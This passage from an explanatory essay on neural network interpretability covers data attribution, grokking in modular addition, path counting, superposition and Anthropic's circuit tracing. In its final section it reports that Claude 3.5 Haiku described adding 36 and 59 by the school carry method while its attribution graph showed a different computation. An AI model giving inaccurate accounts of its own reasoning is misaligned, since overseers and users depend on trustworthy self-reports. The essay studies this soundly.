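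The rankings were almost unrelated. With leave-one-out retraining, the correlation between two networks' influence scores was 0.04 for the digits and under 0.01 for the letters. The most influential tenth of training images overlapped by 19% and 12%, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Changing only the order of the data had a similar effect. The rankings differed this much even though all of the networks were at least about 95% accurate and so nearly always gave the same answers.

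Some faster methods gave much steadier rankings, with correlations above 0.95 in one case. But the steadiest methods were the worst at finding deliberately corrupted training examples, so stable scores aren't necessarily accurate.

K and Søgaard explain the instability by noting that an example's influence depends on the model's state when it trains on that example, and on the other examples in the training set. If two training images are nearly identical, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both changes the result a lot. Each image then gets an influence score near zero. K and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out retraining on a single model is a poor standard for judging other methods, and recommend averaging influence over many states of the model.

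Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, instead distinguish between how the training procedure would behave on average without an example and how one specific model would have turned out without it. If the random seed varies, part of the difference between models comes from chance and can't be predicted from the data. If the starting weights and the order of the data are fixed, the outcome depends only on which examples are included, so a perfect prediction is possible in principle.

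On this view, influence is still meaningful even though it differs between seeds. In the XOR example, removing (1, 1) raises the output by 0.68 for one starting network and by nothing for the other. Both results are correct, but neither is a general fact about (1, 1). A developer needs the result for a particular model to explain that model's output, but needs the average across seeds to choose data for the next model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), a position paper, makes the related claim that the examples that most influenced a model in the past aren't necessarily the best ones to show it next.

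### Checking the estimates by retraining

A formula gives the influence function directly for simple models such as linear regression, but not for neural networks, for which older methods used rough approximations. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, calculates the slopes exactly. It starts at the final prediction and works backwards through the training run, one update at a time. At each update, it uses the chain rule to find how much the examples in that batch contributed and how the final result depended on the state of the model just before. This is similar to backpropagation through a network's layers, except that it goes through the whole history of the weights.

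To test the estimates, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training examples, retrained the model with everything else fixed, and compared the actual loss with the predicted loss. They repeated this for many random subsets, then calculated the correlation between the ranking of the retrained models by actual loss and their ranking by predicted loss. This correlation is called the linear datamodeling score. A score of 1 means that the method put all the retrained models in the right order, and guessing would give a score of 0.

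MAGIC scored 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. On an image classifier it scored 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. The scores fell as the researchers removed more of the data, up to 20%, as we would expect from a linear estimate.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, got an even higher score, 0.995, for the exact calculation on a language model with 92 million parameters. They checked it against 300 models, each retrained without a random 1% of the examples. So for this model, someone could predict almost perfectly how a different choice of data would have changed the loss on a given piece of text.

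Both language-model results are about fine-tuning, in which engineers further train a model that has already learned from a large body of text, using a smaller set. Chen and colleagues used only 2,048 examples. The estimates cover the effect of those examples, but not of the much longer earlier training that taught the model to write.

The calculation also takes a lot of compute. Each prediction needs its own trip back through training, which Ilyas and Engstrom put at three to five times the compute of training the model. Chen and colleagues reduced this by combining many predictions in one trip, but the results became much less reliable as they used fewer trips. For 500 predictions, their best method scored 0.55 with 100 trips and 0.39 with 50.

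### Training from scratch

Training a model from scratch takes longer than fine-tuning and is harder to trace. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to small language models that started from random weights. Half of the training data was web text and half was arithmetic. The data included problems that required multiplying and then adding, but none that required the reverse order. The test had 200 problems such as "take 7, add 45, then multiply by 3".

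For a model with 86 million parameters, the calculation failed over the full run of 30,518 updates. As it worked backwards, the numbers in it grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each update. Over the full run, even 0.4% growth multiplies a number by more than 10⁵², and almost 45% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. When Lee and colleagues capped the numbers to prevent this, the scores were finite but correlated only weakly with the results of retraining, at 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. They used only 12 retrained models per seed, too few to distinguish these values from zero or to rule out a moderate correlation.

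The growing numbers measure how strongly the final loss depends on tiny changes to the model's state at earlier updates. Their growth is evidence for the sensitivity that Stein and Raidl describe. It also means that the straight-line estimate stops being useful long before it reaches the start of the run, so we can't conclude that a real change early in training would make the loss 10⁵² times larger.

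The method worked well over short stretches. Lee and colleagues tested it on a larger model, with 152 million parameters, by tracing the effects of the 100 updates that followed each of four points before, during and after the model learned the skill. The method's estimates correlated with the results of retraining at 0.86 to 0.99. We can therefore reconstruct how the data affected the model over a short period, but we can't join these periods into a reliable account of the whole run.

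The scores for individual blocks of text also applied to only one run. When the researchers changed the seed, batch size or update rule, the new ranking of blocks had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. K and Søgaard had found the same instability. This result extends it to language models and to a method that accurately predicted the results of retraining within each run.

The types of data that had the most influence were more consistent across runs than the individual blocks were. In every run, the most influential blocks included a disproportionate number of worked examples, which set out each step of a problem, and simple facts such as 88 × 2 = 176. Their share of both the most helpful 5% of blocks and the most harmful 5% was more than twice normal. Averaging their scores would have hidden this, because the helpful and harmful effects largely cancelled out.

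Lee and colleagues tested which types of data the model needed by training it from the point where the skill was starting to appear, with one type removed each time, for eight passes through the remaining data. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems. It solved 148 when the same amount of data was removed at random, and 126 without the simple facts. Removing problems written in ordinary sentences made little difference. Because they actually retrained the model, using three seeds, the result supports the claim that it would not have learned the skill without worked examples. It is less clear what the examples taught the model. They had the same layout as the test problems, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to write its answers.

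Leave-one-out retraining remains rare because it takes so much computation. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a test on a small version of the language model GPT-2. The researchers chose 50 training sequences before calculating any scores, then trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out one of those sequences. They did this with 50 random seeds, so measuring the effects of 50 sequences took 2,550 training runs. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), which traces the sources of generated text, describes full retraining for only four test samples.

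Researchers can also test an attribution method with less compute by checking whether it ranks known supporting examples first, such as a document that contains a fact in the model's output. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes this as one of the two main kinds of evaluation, alongside retraining on subsets. But a document can contain a fact without being the reason the model produces it. If a thousand other documents contain the same fact, the model would probably have learned it without that one.

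### A skill that appears late

We may also want to explain why a model learned a skill at all. The best-understood case is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 12 hours, 10 + 3 = 1, and on one with 59 hours, 58 + 3 = 2. Researchers train a small network on some of the possible pairs of numbers and test it on the rest.

These networks show the grokking mentioned in the previous section. They memorise the training pairs early, make little visible progress during much more training, and then quite suddenly get the other pairs right too. An accuracy log shows when this happened but not why.

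Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm inside such a network. The network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds the angles. For 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, the angles are 300° and 90°, which add up to 390°. That is one full turn plus 30°, the position of 1.

A network works with weighted sums and not with angles as such, so it represents a number a by two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/p, where p is the number of hours and k is the frequency, which says how many positions around the circle each step of 1 takes. The network can then use a rule from school trigonometry:

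cos(u + v) = cos u · cos v − sin u · sin v

A matching rule gives the sine. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

One circle doesn't separate the answers well. With 59 hours and k = 1, the right answer scores 1, but an answer that is off by 1 scores 0.994. With k = 17, the answer that is off by 1 scores only −0.24, but one that is off by 7 scores 0.994. If the network adds the two scores, the right answer gets 2, the answer off by 1 gets about 0.76, and the answer off by 7 gets about 1.73. Networks therefore use several frequencies at once. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the networks in the 2023 study used three to eight frequencies, and that the researchers in that study tested their account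 by removing parts of the mechanism.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew what the finished mechanism looked like, they could measure how much of it was present earlier in training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, the mechanism grew gradually while test accuracy seemed stuck. Accuracy jumped when the mechanism was complete, and training then removed the parts that had stored memorised answers.

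These measurements make the log far easier to read, but they don't explain why the general mechanism replaced memorisation. Vikrant Varma and colleagues offered a reason in 2023. Their networks used weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every update and so favours whichever mechanism works with smaller weights. Memorising more training examples requires larger weights, but the general mechanism needs the same weights however many examples there are. With enough examples, memorising needs the larger weights, so the general mechanism replaces it.

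This account predicted the results of training runs that nobody had yet tried. If a network has learned the general mechanism and engineers then continue training it on a much smaller data set, it should go back to memorising. A network trained on a data set of the size at which the two mechanisms are about equally efficient should generalise late and only partly. Varma and colleagues observed both effects, which they called ungrokking and semi-grokking. We can use their explanation to work out what would have happened with less data, although it doesn't cover the history of any individual weight.

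### Two algorithms for one task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can learn modular addition in another way. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to add on a 59-hour clock. Attention, a component of transformers, lets one input control how strongly another counts. This makes it easy to multiply values, as the trigonometric rule requires. The researchers switched this control off in some of the networks.

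Networks with normal attention learned the method above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Networks without normal attention learned another method, called the Pizza. These networks also place the numbers on a circle, but then take the point halfway between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to work out which line the halfway point is on, much like finding a slice of pizza.

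The Pizza method has a weakness that the Clock lacks. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their halfway point exactly at the centre, although 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10. The network can't tell from that point which answer is right. More generally, its score for the right answer gets smaller as the two inputs get closer to opposite:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

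Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The researchers could therefore tell the methods apart by checking whether the score for the right answer depended on the difference between the inputs. They also reduced a network without attention to one circle at a time and compared its outputs with both formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the outputs, and the Clock formula for about 75%. The network's accuracy fell to 33% with only one circle but was 91% with three, because different circles have different pairs of opposite numbers and can make up for each other's errors.

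When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched quite sharply from one method to the other. The network's width also affected which method it learned, and small changes in the settings or starting weights could lead to a different method from the same training data. Some networks used several imperfect copies of the Pizza method in parallel, and others used more complicated methods. So networks that are trained on identical data and give nearly identical answers may still use different algorithms, even for a task as simple as clock arithmetic.

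McCracken and colleagues argue that the two methods are versions of one more abstract scheme. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. For example, many numbers leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and many leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but 10 is the only number below 91 that does both. Similarly, each hidden unit in the networks responds to a group of possible answers that are close together on one of the circles. Units with other frequencies respond to other groups, and the right answer is the one the groups have in common.

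To test this, they trained networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, on clocks of many sizes. They had predicted that the number of frequencies would grow only with the logarithm of the number of hours, so a much larger clock would need just a few more frequencies. The measurements closely matched this prediction, although it assumes that each unit follows a single wave. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a similar reconciliation. It treats the two inputs as a point on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and the answer as a point on a circle. It hypothesizes that the Clock and the Pizza map the same torus to the same circle through different intermediate steps.

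Whether the networks have learned the same thing depends on what we want to explain. The shared scheme explains why a few frequencies are enough, and we can apply it to a new network before looking inside. But we need the halfway points to explain why a Pizza network with one circle fails when the inputs are opposite each other.

The scheme also treats the choice of frequencies as random. One of the Pizza networks used 3, 17 and 44, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that the circles for these frequencies began with an advantage in the random starting weights. This could be tested by removing that advantage, retraining the network from the altered weights, and seeing whether it settles on other frequencies.

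## Why is the path from input to output so hard to follow?

Once training is over, we can ignore how the weights got their values and work through the arithmetic from an input to an output. For the first XOR network, this takes a few seconds and fully explains the output. A larger network mostly repeats the same operations, so it isn't obvious why the same approach should stop working.

### Five contributions that add up to zero

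One way to explain an output is to divide it among the paths that lead to it. A path is a chain of connections from one input, through one unit in each layer, to the output. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) gives a general rule for ReLU networks. A path's contribution is the product of its input and the weights along it, but it counts only if every hidden unit on the path is active, meaning that the unit's weighted sum is above zero. A bias counts as a path that starts at its own unit. The output is the sum of these contributions.

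For the input (1, 1), both hidden units in the first XOR network are active:

| Path | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ → h₁ → y | 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 |
| x₂ → h₁ → y | 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 |
| x₁ → h₂ → y | 1 × 1 × (−2) | −2 |
| x₂ → h₂ → y | 1 × 1 × (−2) | −2 |
| bias of h₂ → y | −1 × (−2) | 2 |
| Total | | 0 |

The other two biases are 0. No single path is the reason for the output, because leaving out any one of the five would change the total to −1, 2 or −2. We also can't simply say that x₁ raised or lowered the output, since it adds 1 through one hidden unit and subtracts 2 through the other.

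The second XOR network, which takes the difference between the inputs, also outputs 0 for (1, 1). But both of its hidden values are 0, so it has no active paths. Two networks can therefore produce the same output even when one has five contributions that cancel out and the other has none.

### From seven paths to 10²²

The XOR network has seven paths, four from the inputs and three from the biases. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) counts paths quickly by setting every parameter to 1 and running the network once. If both inputs are also 1, each hidden unit has the value 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the output is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7.

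A network with 100 inputs, ten hidden layers of 100 units each and one output has 100,100 weights if every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. A path can start at any of the 100 inputs and go through any of the 100 units in each hidden layer, so there are 100¹¹, or 10²², paths even without the biases. Reading one path per second would take about 300 trillion years.

*Path-conditioned training* gives the counts for some well-known image classifiers, applied to pictures 32 pixels wide and 32 high:

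| Network | Parameters | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 2.24 × 10⁵³ |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 2.64 × 10¹³⁶ |
| VGG-16 | 138.4 million | 5.89 × 10⁵⁴ |

VGG-16 has more than five times as many parameters as ResNet-50 but far fewer paths from input to output. VGG-16 has 16 main layers and ResNet-50 has 50, and each extra layer multiplies the number of paths while only adding to the number of parameters. So the parameter count alone is a poor guide to the number of paths.

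A computer can run the network without tracing each path separately, because each unit adds up what it receives and passes on a single number. The network with 100 inputs therefore needs only about 100,000 multiplications, which a person doing one per second could finish in about 28 hours. But the adding also hides the individual contributions. A unit that passes on 0.7 could have computed 0.9 − 0.2 or 5.3 − 4.6, and the next layer receives the same number either way.

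Following the paths would be more practical if only a few of them mattered. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports a test on a three-layer network with more than a billion paths. The paths with the largest contributions, less than 0.1% of the total, accounted for half of a change in the output. That leaves far fewer paths to follow, but 0.1% of a billion is still a million, and the other half of the change is still unexplained.

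The researchers also found it hard to pick out the top paths. When they searched layer by layer, keeping only the most important connections at each stage, they had to list about 100 times as many paths as they wanted in order to find them all. When they kept the most important units instead, that number grew by about another factor of 100. A path's importance depends on the whole chain, so a search that looks at one layer at a time can easily discard an important path too early.

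Paths are easier to read when units are grouped. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses "path" for a sequence of small groups of units, with one group per layer. For a picture of a fox, the method found two paths, which picked out features such as the eyes and an ear. Here too, the answer "fox" depended on more than one path.

There may also be several equally good ways to reduce a network to its important parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment in which Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions like XOR. They then searched exhaustively for circuits, meaning parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found multiple circuits that made no errors, and multiple interpretations of the same circuit. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

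### Paths that switch on and off

The input determines which paths contribute to the output. *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (2025) assigns each path an activity of 1 if all the units on it are active, and 0 otherwise. In the XOR network, h₂ is inactive for the input (1, 0), so the three paths through it have activity 0. Only the path from x₁ through h₁ contributes to the output.

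As long as the same units stay active, a ReLU network is just a weighted sum. We can add up all the active paths from each input and replace them with one number. For the XOR network, this gives two formulas:

y = x₁ + x₂, when only h₁ is active

y = 2 − x₁ − x₂, when both hidden units are active

Saying that the output is the sum of the inputs correctly explains (1, 0) but not (1, 1), where each input lowers the output by 1. So x₁ has opposite effects depending on x₂, even though its weights never change.

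The same method works on the larger network. For any one input, the 10²² paths reduce to 100 numbers, one for each input value, plus a constant. Together, these describe exactly how the output depends on the inputs, and they fit on a page. For a single prediction, the number of paths is therefore less of an obstacle than it looks.

But those 100 numbers hold only while the same units are active. Each of the network's 1,000 hidden units can be on or off, which gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, conceivable patterns. Many of these can't occur, but nobody could list all the ones that can. In the XOR network, for instance, h₂ is never active without h₁. If a bank used a network with 1,000 hidden units, the formula for a rejected applicant might show that a slightly higher income would have helped. A much higher income could switch some units on or off, and then the formula would no longer apply. The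 formula for the next applicant might be different too.

### Interchangeable units

As in the XOR network, swapping hidden units along with their weights doesn't change the function, so a layer of ten units has 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 equivalent orders. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of parameter changes that don't affect a network's function, credits Robert Hecht-Nielsen with observing this in 1990. The numbers for each layer multiply together, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) explains, so ten layers of 100 units have about 10¹⁵⁸⁰ equivalent arrangements.

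We can also rescale a ReLU unit without changing the network's output, by multiplying its incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. If we rescale h₂ in the XOR network by 10, its incoming weights become 10 and 10, its bias −10 and its outgoing weight −0.2. The value of h₂ for (1, 1) is then 10 instead of 1, but its contribution to the output is still −2. The size of a single weight therefore means little on its own. The product of the weights along a path is more informative because rescaling doesn't change it, which is one reason Gonon and colleagues work with paths.

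Because of these equivalences, we can't infer what a unit does from its position, though they don't make the arithmetic of a particular network any harder. If a researcher works out what the seventh unit in a layer does, the seventh unit may do something different after another training run. The researcher has to match the units of the two networks before reusing the finding.

This is probably the mildest obstacle in this section. Engineers already match units when they merge models, as *Interfaces and Modules* notes, and not all networks have this much freedom. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) lists two designs that break the symmetry between hidden units. One adds linear residual connections, which carry values past a layer and add them back afterwards. The other is sparse, meaning that many connections are missing.

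### Units that respond to several things

Paths are harder to interpret because a unit often stands for more than one feature. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a city name. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that fires in response to many unrelated features. As an illustration, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, proper names and pieces of computer code, depending on the context. We can't tell which of the four was in the text from a high value in this neuron, or from knowing that an important path goes through it.

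A leading explanation is superposition. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, which for one layer means more features than units. It does this by giving each feature its own combination of unit values, called a direction, and letting the directions overlap.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the example of storing three colours in two dimensions. We can work this out with numbers by placing the colours' directions at equal angles around a circle:

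red = (1, 0), green = (−0.5, 0.87), blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

The two hidden values are the sum of the directions of all the colours present. To read a colour back, we multiply the first hidden value by the first number in that colour's direction, do the same with the second, add the results, and turn anything negative into 0:

| Colours present | Hidden values | Red reading | Green reading | Blue reading |
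|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are right when only one colour is present. With red and green together, both readings are half what they should be. With all three colours, the hidden values are the same as with none. The first hidden value also responds to every colour, so there is no "red unit".

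This method of storing colours works well only if they rarely occur together. If each colour is present in half of the inputs, independently of the others, two or more are present half of the time, and the network makes many errors. If each is present in 1% of the inputs, two or more are present only about once in 3,400 inputs. Features that are rarely present are called sparse, and a network can store many of them in a small number of units with few errors. Most things that a text might mention are absent from most texts, so superposition is likely in language models.

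In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic showed that training can produce this arrangement without anyone designing it. They trained small networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions, and varied how sparse the features were. When the features were sparse enough, the networks stored more than two of them. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), which studies a related model, says the earlier work found distinct phases, in which superposition was either significant or completely absent. Superposition increased as inputs became sparser, and features of similar importance were more likely to share dimensions.

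The evidence from full-sized networks is less direct. *Decom-Renorm-Merge* (2025) cites two studies that found individual neurons in image classifiers that respond to several different patterns. The Anthropic researchers report that some neurons in the models they studied match a single clear feature, but that this seems to be rare in large language models.

These observations show that polysemantic units are common, but superposition isn't the only possible cause. Suppose a layer with two units represents only two features, with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Both units respond to both features, although each feature could have its own unit. Because the directions are at right angles, we could read both features without interference by looking at the two units together, even when the features occur at the same time. The small trained networks show that superposition can occur and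 under which conditions, but a mixed unit in a large network could also have this simpler cause.

If superposition is common in large networks, listing all the units and their values gives us the wrong parts to work with. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) suggests seeing a polysemantic network as a compressed version of a larger one in which each neuron represents a single concept. Some interpretability methods try to recover those concepts from the compressed version, with mixed success.

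### Three hundred lines of code

Ordinary software can also be hard to follow, because a computer can take many paths through a program. Symons and Horner (2014) count these paths in *Software Intensive Science*. An instruction such as "if the mass is less than 10, go to line 100" creates two paths, and each further instruction of this kind doubles the number. They estimate that programs have about one such instruction for every ten lines, so a program of M lines has about 2 to the power of M/10 paths.

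By this estimate, a program of 1,000 lines has about 10³⁰ paths. Testing one per second would take around 10¹³ times the age of the universe. Symons and Horner put the practical limit at about 10⁸ paths, or roughly 300 lines. But 300 lines would give about 10⁹ paths, so the limit should be closer to 270 lines. The difference hardly matters, because a lot of scientific software has more than 50,000 lines.

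Symons and Horner are mainly concerned with errors. Tests of other paths may not reveal a mistake in an untested one, and they argue that ordinary statistical sampling can't solve this problem. They consider several ways around it, such as using a second program to run the tests, but say that the second program would need testing too. They accept that some paths don't matter in practice, such as those a car's airbag software would follow above 300 miles per hour. For a pacemaker, however, they think every path needs testing, and they note that engineers keep typical pacemaker software simple for this reason.

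The calculation also applies to neural networks, but a program follows one path each time it runs, while a network can use a huge number at once. The closest match to a program's path is a pattern of active units. Thirty ReLU units have up to 2³⁰ patterns, the same as the estimate for 300 lines of code, so nobody could test every pattern in the network with 1,000 hidden units.

That doesn't make it impossible to understand. Programmers understand programs much longer than 300 lines without following every route. If part of a program converts Fahrenheit to Celsius, a programmer can check that part once, name it clearly and stop thinking about its contents. Similarly, the structured testing described by NIST, the US standards institute, requires a number of tests proportional to a program's complexity, which is far fewer than one per possible path.

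In *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, Newman (2015) argues that large software is opaque because of poor design, especially a failure to divide the program into manageable components, rather than because of its size. Checking every path is impossible, but in well-designed software it is also unnecessary. Newman cites a study of a large software system in which errors that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to fix as errors within one component. They were also six to eight times more likely to persist from one release to the next.

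Newman defends computer simulations, but the argument counts against trained networks. Good design requires someone to decide what each component is for before building it. Engineers divide a network into layers, but they don't usually give each layer a separate job, and they don't name the units. A change to one weight in the first layer can affect values in every later layer. If software becomes opaque when nobody divides the work into clear parts, we should expect trained networks to be opaque for the same reason.

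However, a network can have parts that nobody planned. In the modular addition networks, training produced separate circles for different frequencies, which researchers could study one at a time. Symons and Horner's estimate rules out checking a large network case by case, but researchers may still be able to understand one by finding components like these.

### Grasping a model at once or in parts

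In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, the philosopher John Zerilli calls a model fathomable if a person can grasp all of it at once, which includes being able to go through every calculation for a prediction in a reasonable time. He calls a model intelligible if people can inspect it part by part, even if it is too large to grasp as a whole. Suppose a bank adds up a credit score from 5,000 inputs, each with its own weight. Nobody can keep 5,000 weights in mind, but anyone can look up the weight on income and see how much an extra pound adds to the score, whatever the other inputs are.

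Zerilli argues that deep neural networks are neither fathomable nor intelligible. His reasons are that they have very many inputs and model nonlinear relationships, so we can't separate the effect of one input from the effects of the others. He considers them only tractable, which means that every calculation is explicit and a computer can carry it out, and he puts humans in the same category.

Anders Søgaard objects that a model doesn't have to be linear to be intelligible, because non-linear rules can be very simple. Suppose a small, transparent model estimates the probability that a product review is positive. We add a rule that outputs "confident" if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. The rule isn't linear, because the output changes from "confident" to "not confident" and back again as the probability rises, but it is easy to understand. The XOR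 network is another counterexample, since it isn't linear but a table with four rows is enough to understand it.

The objection works against the idea that intelligible models must be linear, but Zerilli may not need that idea. He says a linear model stays intelligible however large it gets, which doesn't imply that only linear models are intelligible. He also classifies random forests as intelligible, although they combine many decision trees and aren't linear. He does need to explain why a large network is harder to inspect in parts than a large forest, and non-linearity alone can't explain that. Whether size is enough to explain the difference is a separate dispute.

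A better reason is that a network's weights and units are often hard to interpret on their own. The weight on income in the bank's score means the same thing for every applicant, but the effect of a weight in a network depends on which other units are active, and a single unit may respond to several unrelated features. Zerilli compares networks to a type of system that the psychologist David Marr described in 1977, with many simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". If that is true of a network, no summary of it can be both complete and much shorter than the calculation itself. The XOR network does have a simpler description, since we can say that it counts the ones and cancels a count of two. We can only find out whether a large network has one by looking for it and testing whether it predicts what the network does.

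## How much of that path can present tools trace?

Many explanation tools don't look for a simpler description inside the network. They build one outside it, from the network's inputs and outputs.

### Explanations that match only the output

In its simplest form, a saliency map gives the slope of the output with respect to each input. For a photograph, it marks the pixels where a small change would affect the classification most. A surrogate model is a simpler approximation of the original network, such as a short list of rules.

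Critics object that saliency maps and surrogates can match a network's outputs without matching its computation. For the input (1, 1), the first XOR network outputs 0, with a slope of −1 for each input. The formula y = 2 − x₁ − x₂ has the same output and slopes there but no hidden units, so a saliency map can't show that each input to the network adds 1 along one path and subtracts 2 along another. Similarly, the surrogate rule "output 1 if the inputs differ" gives the right answer for all four inputs, but the network counts its inputs rather than comparing them.

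The slopes can still be useful to a rejected loan applicant, but they don't show how the network reached its decision. For that, we need a method that also describes the intermediate steps correctly.

### Replacing units with features

Researchers at Anthropic published a method for finding those steps, called circuit tracing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models.

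The model is a transformer, which reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Its attention layers move information between tokens. Other layers process the information at each token, using hidden units like those in the XOR network but many more of them. Superposition makes these units hard to interpret, so the researchers replace them.

The replacement is a second network called a cross-layer transcoder. It receives the same values as the model's hidden units and learns to reproduce their output, but it has many more units, called features, and only a few are active at a time. For the three colours stored in two hidden values, an ideal transcoder would have one feature for each colour. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active on each token.

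Training the transcoder means minimizing two penalties. One is the squared difference between its output and that of the original units. The other increases with the number and strength of active features, which pushes the transcoder to use only a few at once. Training determines what the features stand for, and researchers label them afterwards by looking at the texts that activate each one and the output tokens it makes more likely.

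The copy is imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the original units of a smaller, 18-layer model with the largest transcoder they had trained for it. The model's most likely next token stayed the same in about half of the test cases, which excluded the easiest ones, where the original model was at least 80% confident.

To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the copy by measuring the transcoder's errors and adding them back as fixed numbers. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, at their values in the original model. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

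### From a graph to a tested claim

With the attention patterns fixed, a feature's total input is a plain sum, much as the XOR network is while the same units stay active. Each feature that feeds into it contributes its value times the weight of the connection. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs.

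Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. They convert the contributions entering each node into shares by taking their absolute sizes and scaling them to add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all the paths between them. Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from feature F and 40% from feature G, and one word supplies half of F's input and a quarter of G's. The word's influence is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4.

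The computer doesn't need to list the paths. If A is the table of shares, the influence of every node on every other is:

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The shares ignore signs, so two contributions that cancel each other out both count as influential.

Pruning usually removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained. The pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

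The graph is still only a hypothesis, because it describes the copy. To test it, researchers change features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model did use the state as an intermediate step. The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which suggests that a memorised shortcut contributed to the answer too.

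### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, as people learn to do at school. The attribution graph shows a different method.

The graph has two main parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other route finds only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95.

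The model needs the feature for the pair because a single step can't recognise a sum, much as a network without a hidden layer can't compute XOR. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a feature can't be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 without also being active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because its weighted sums for the first two add up to the same total as those for the last two.

When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. They note that 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But the school method also gives 98 for 39 + 59, so we can't tell from this result which method the model used. The separation between the two routes is more informative. Suppressing the last-digit features left the size estimate mostly intact, and suppressing the size features did not affect the last-digit route. The school method doesn't use an estimate near 92, and it can't finish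 the tens until the ones have produced a carry. The transcoder may have missed a carrying step, but the routes it found clearly differ from the model's description.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that weren't arithmetic problems, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model correctly predicted the volume's year, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Their account of one sum therefore also helped to explain the model's output in a very different text.

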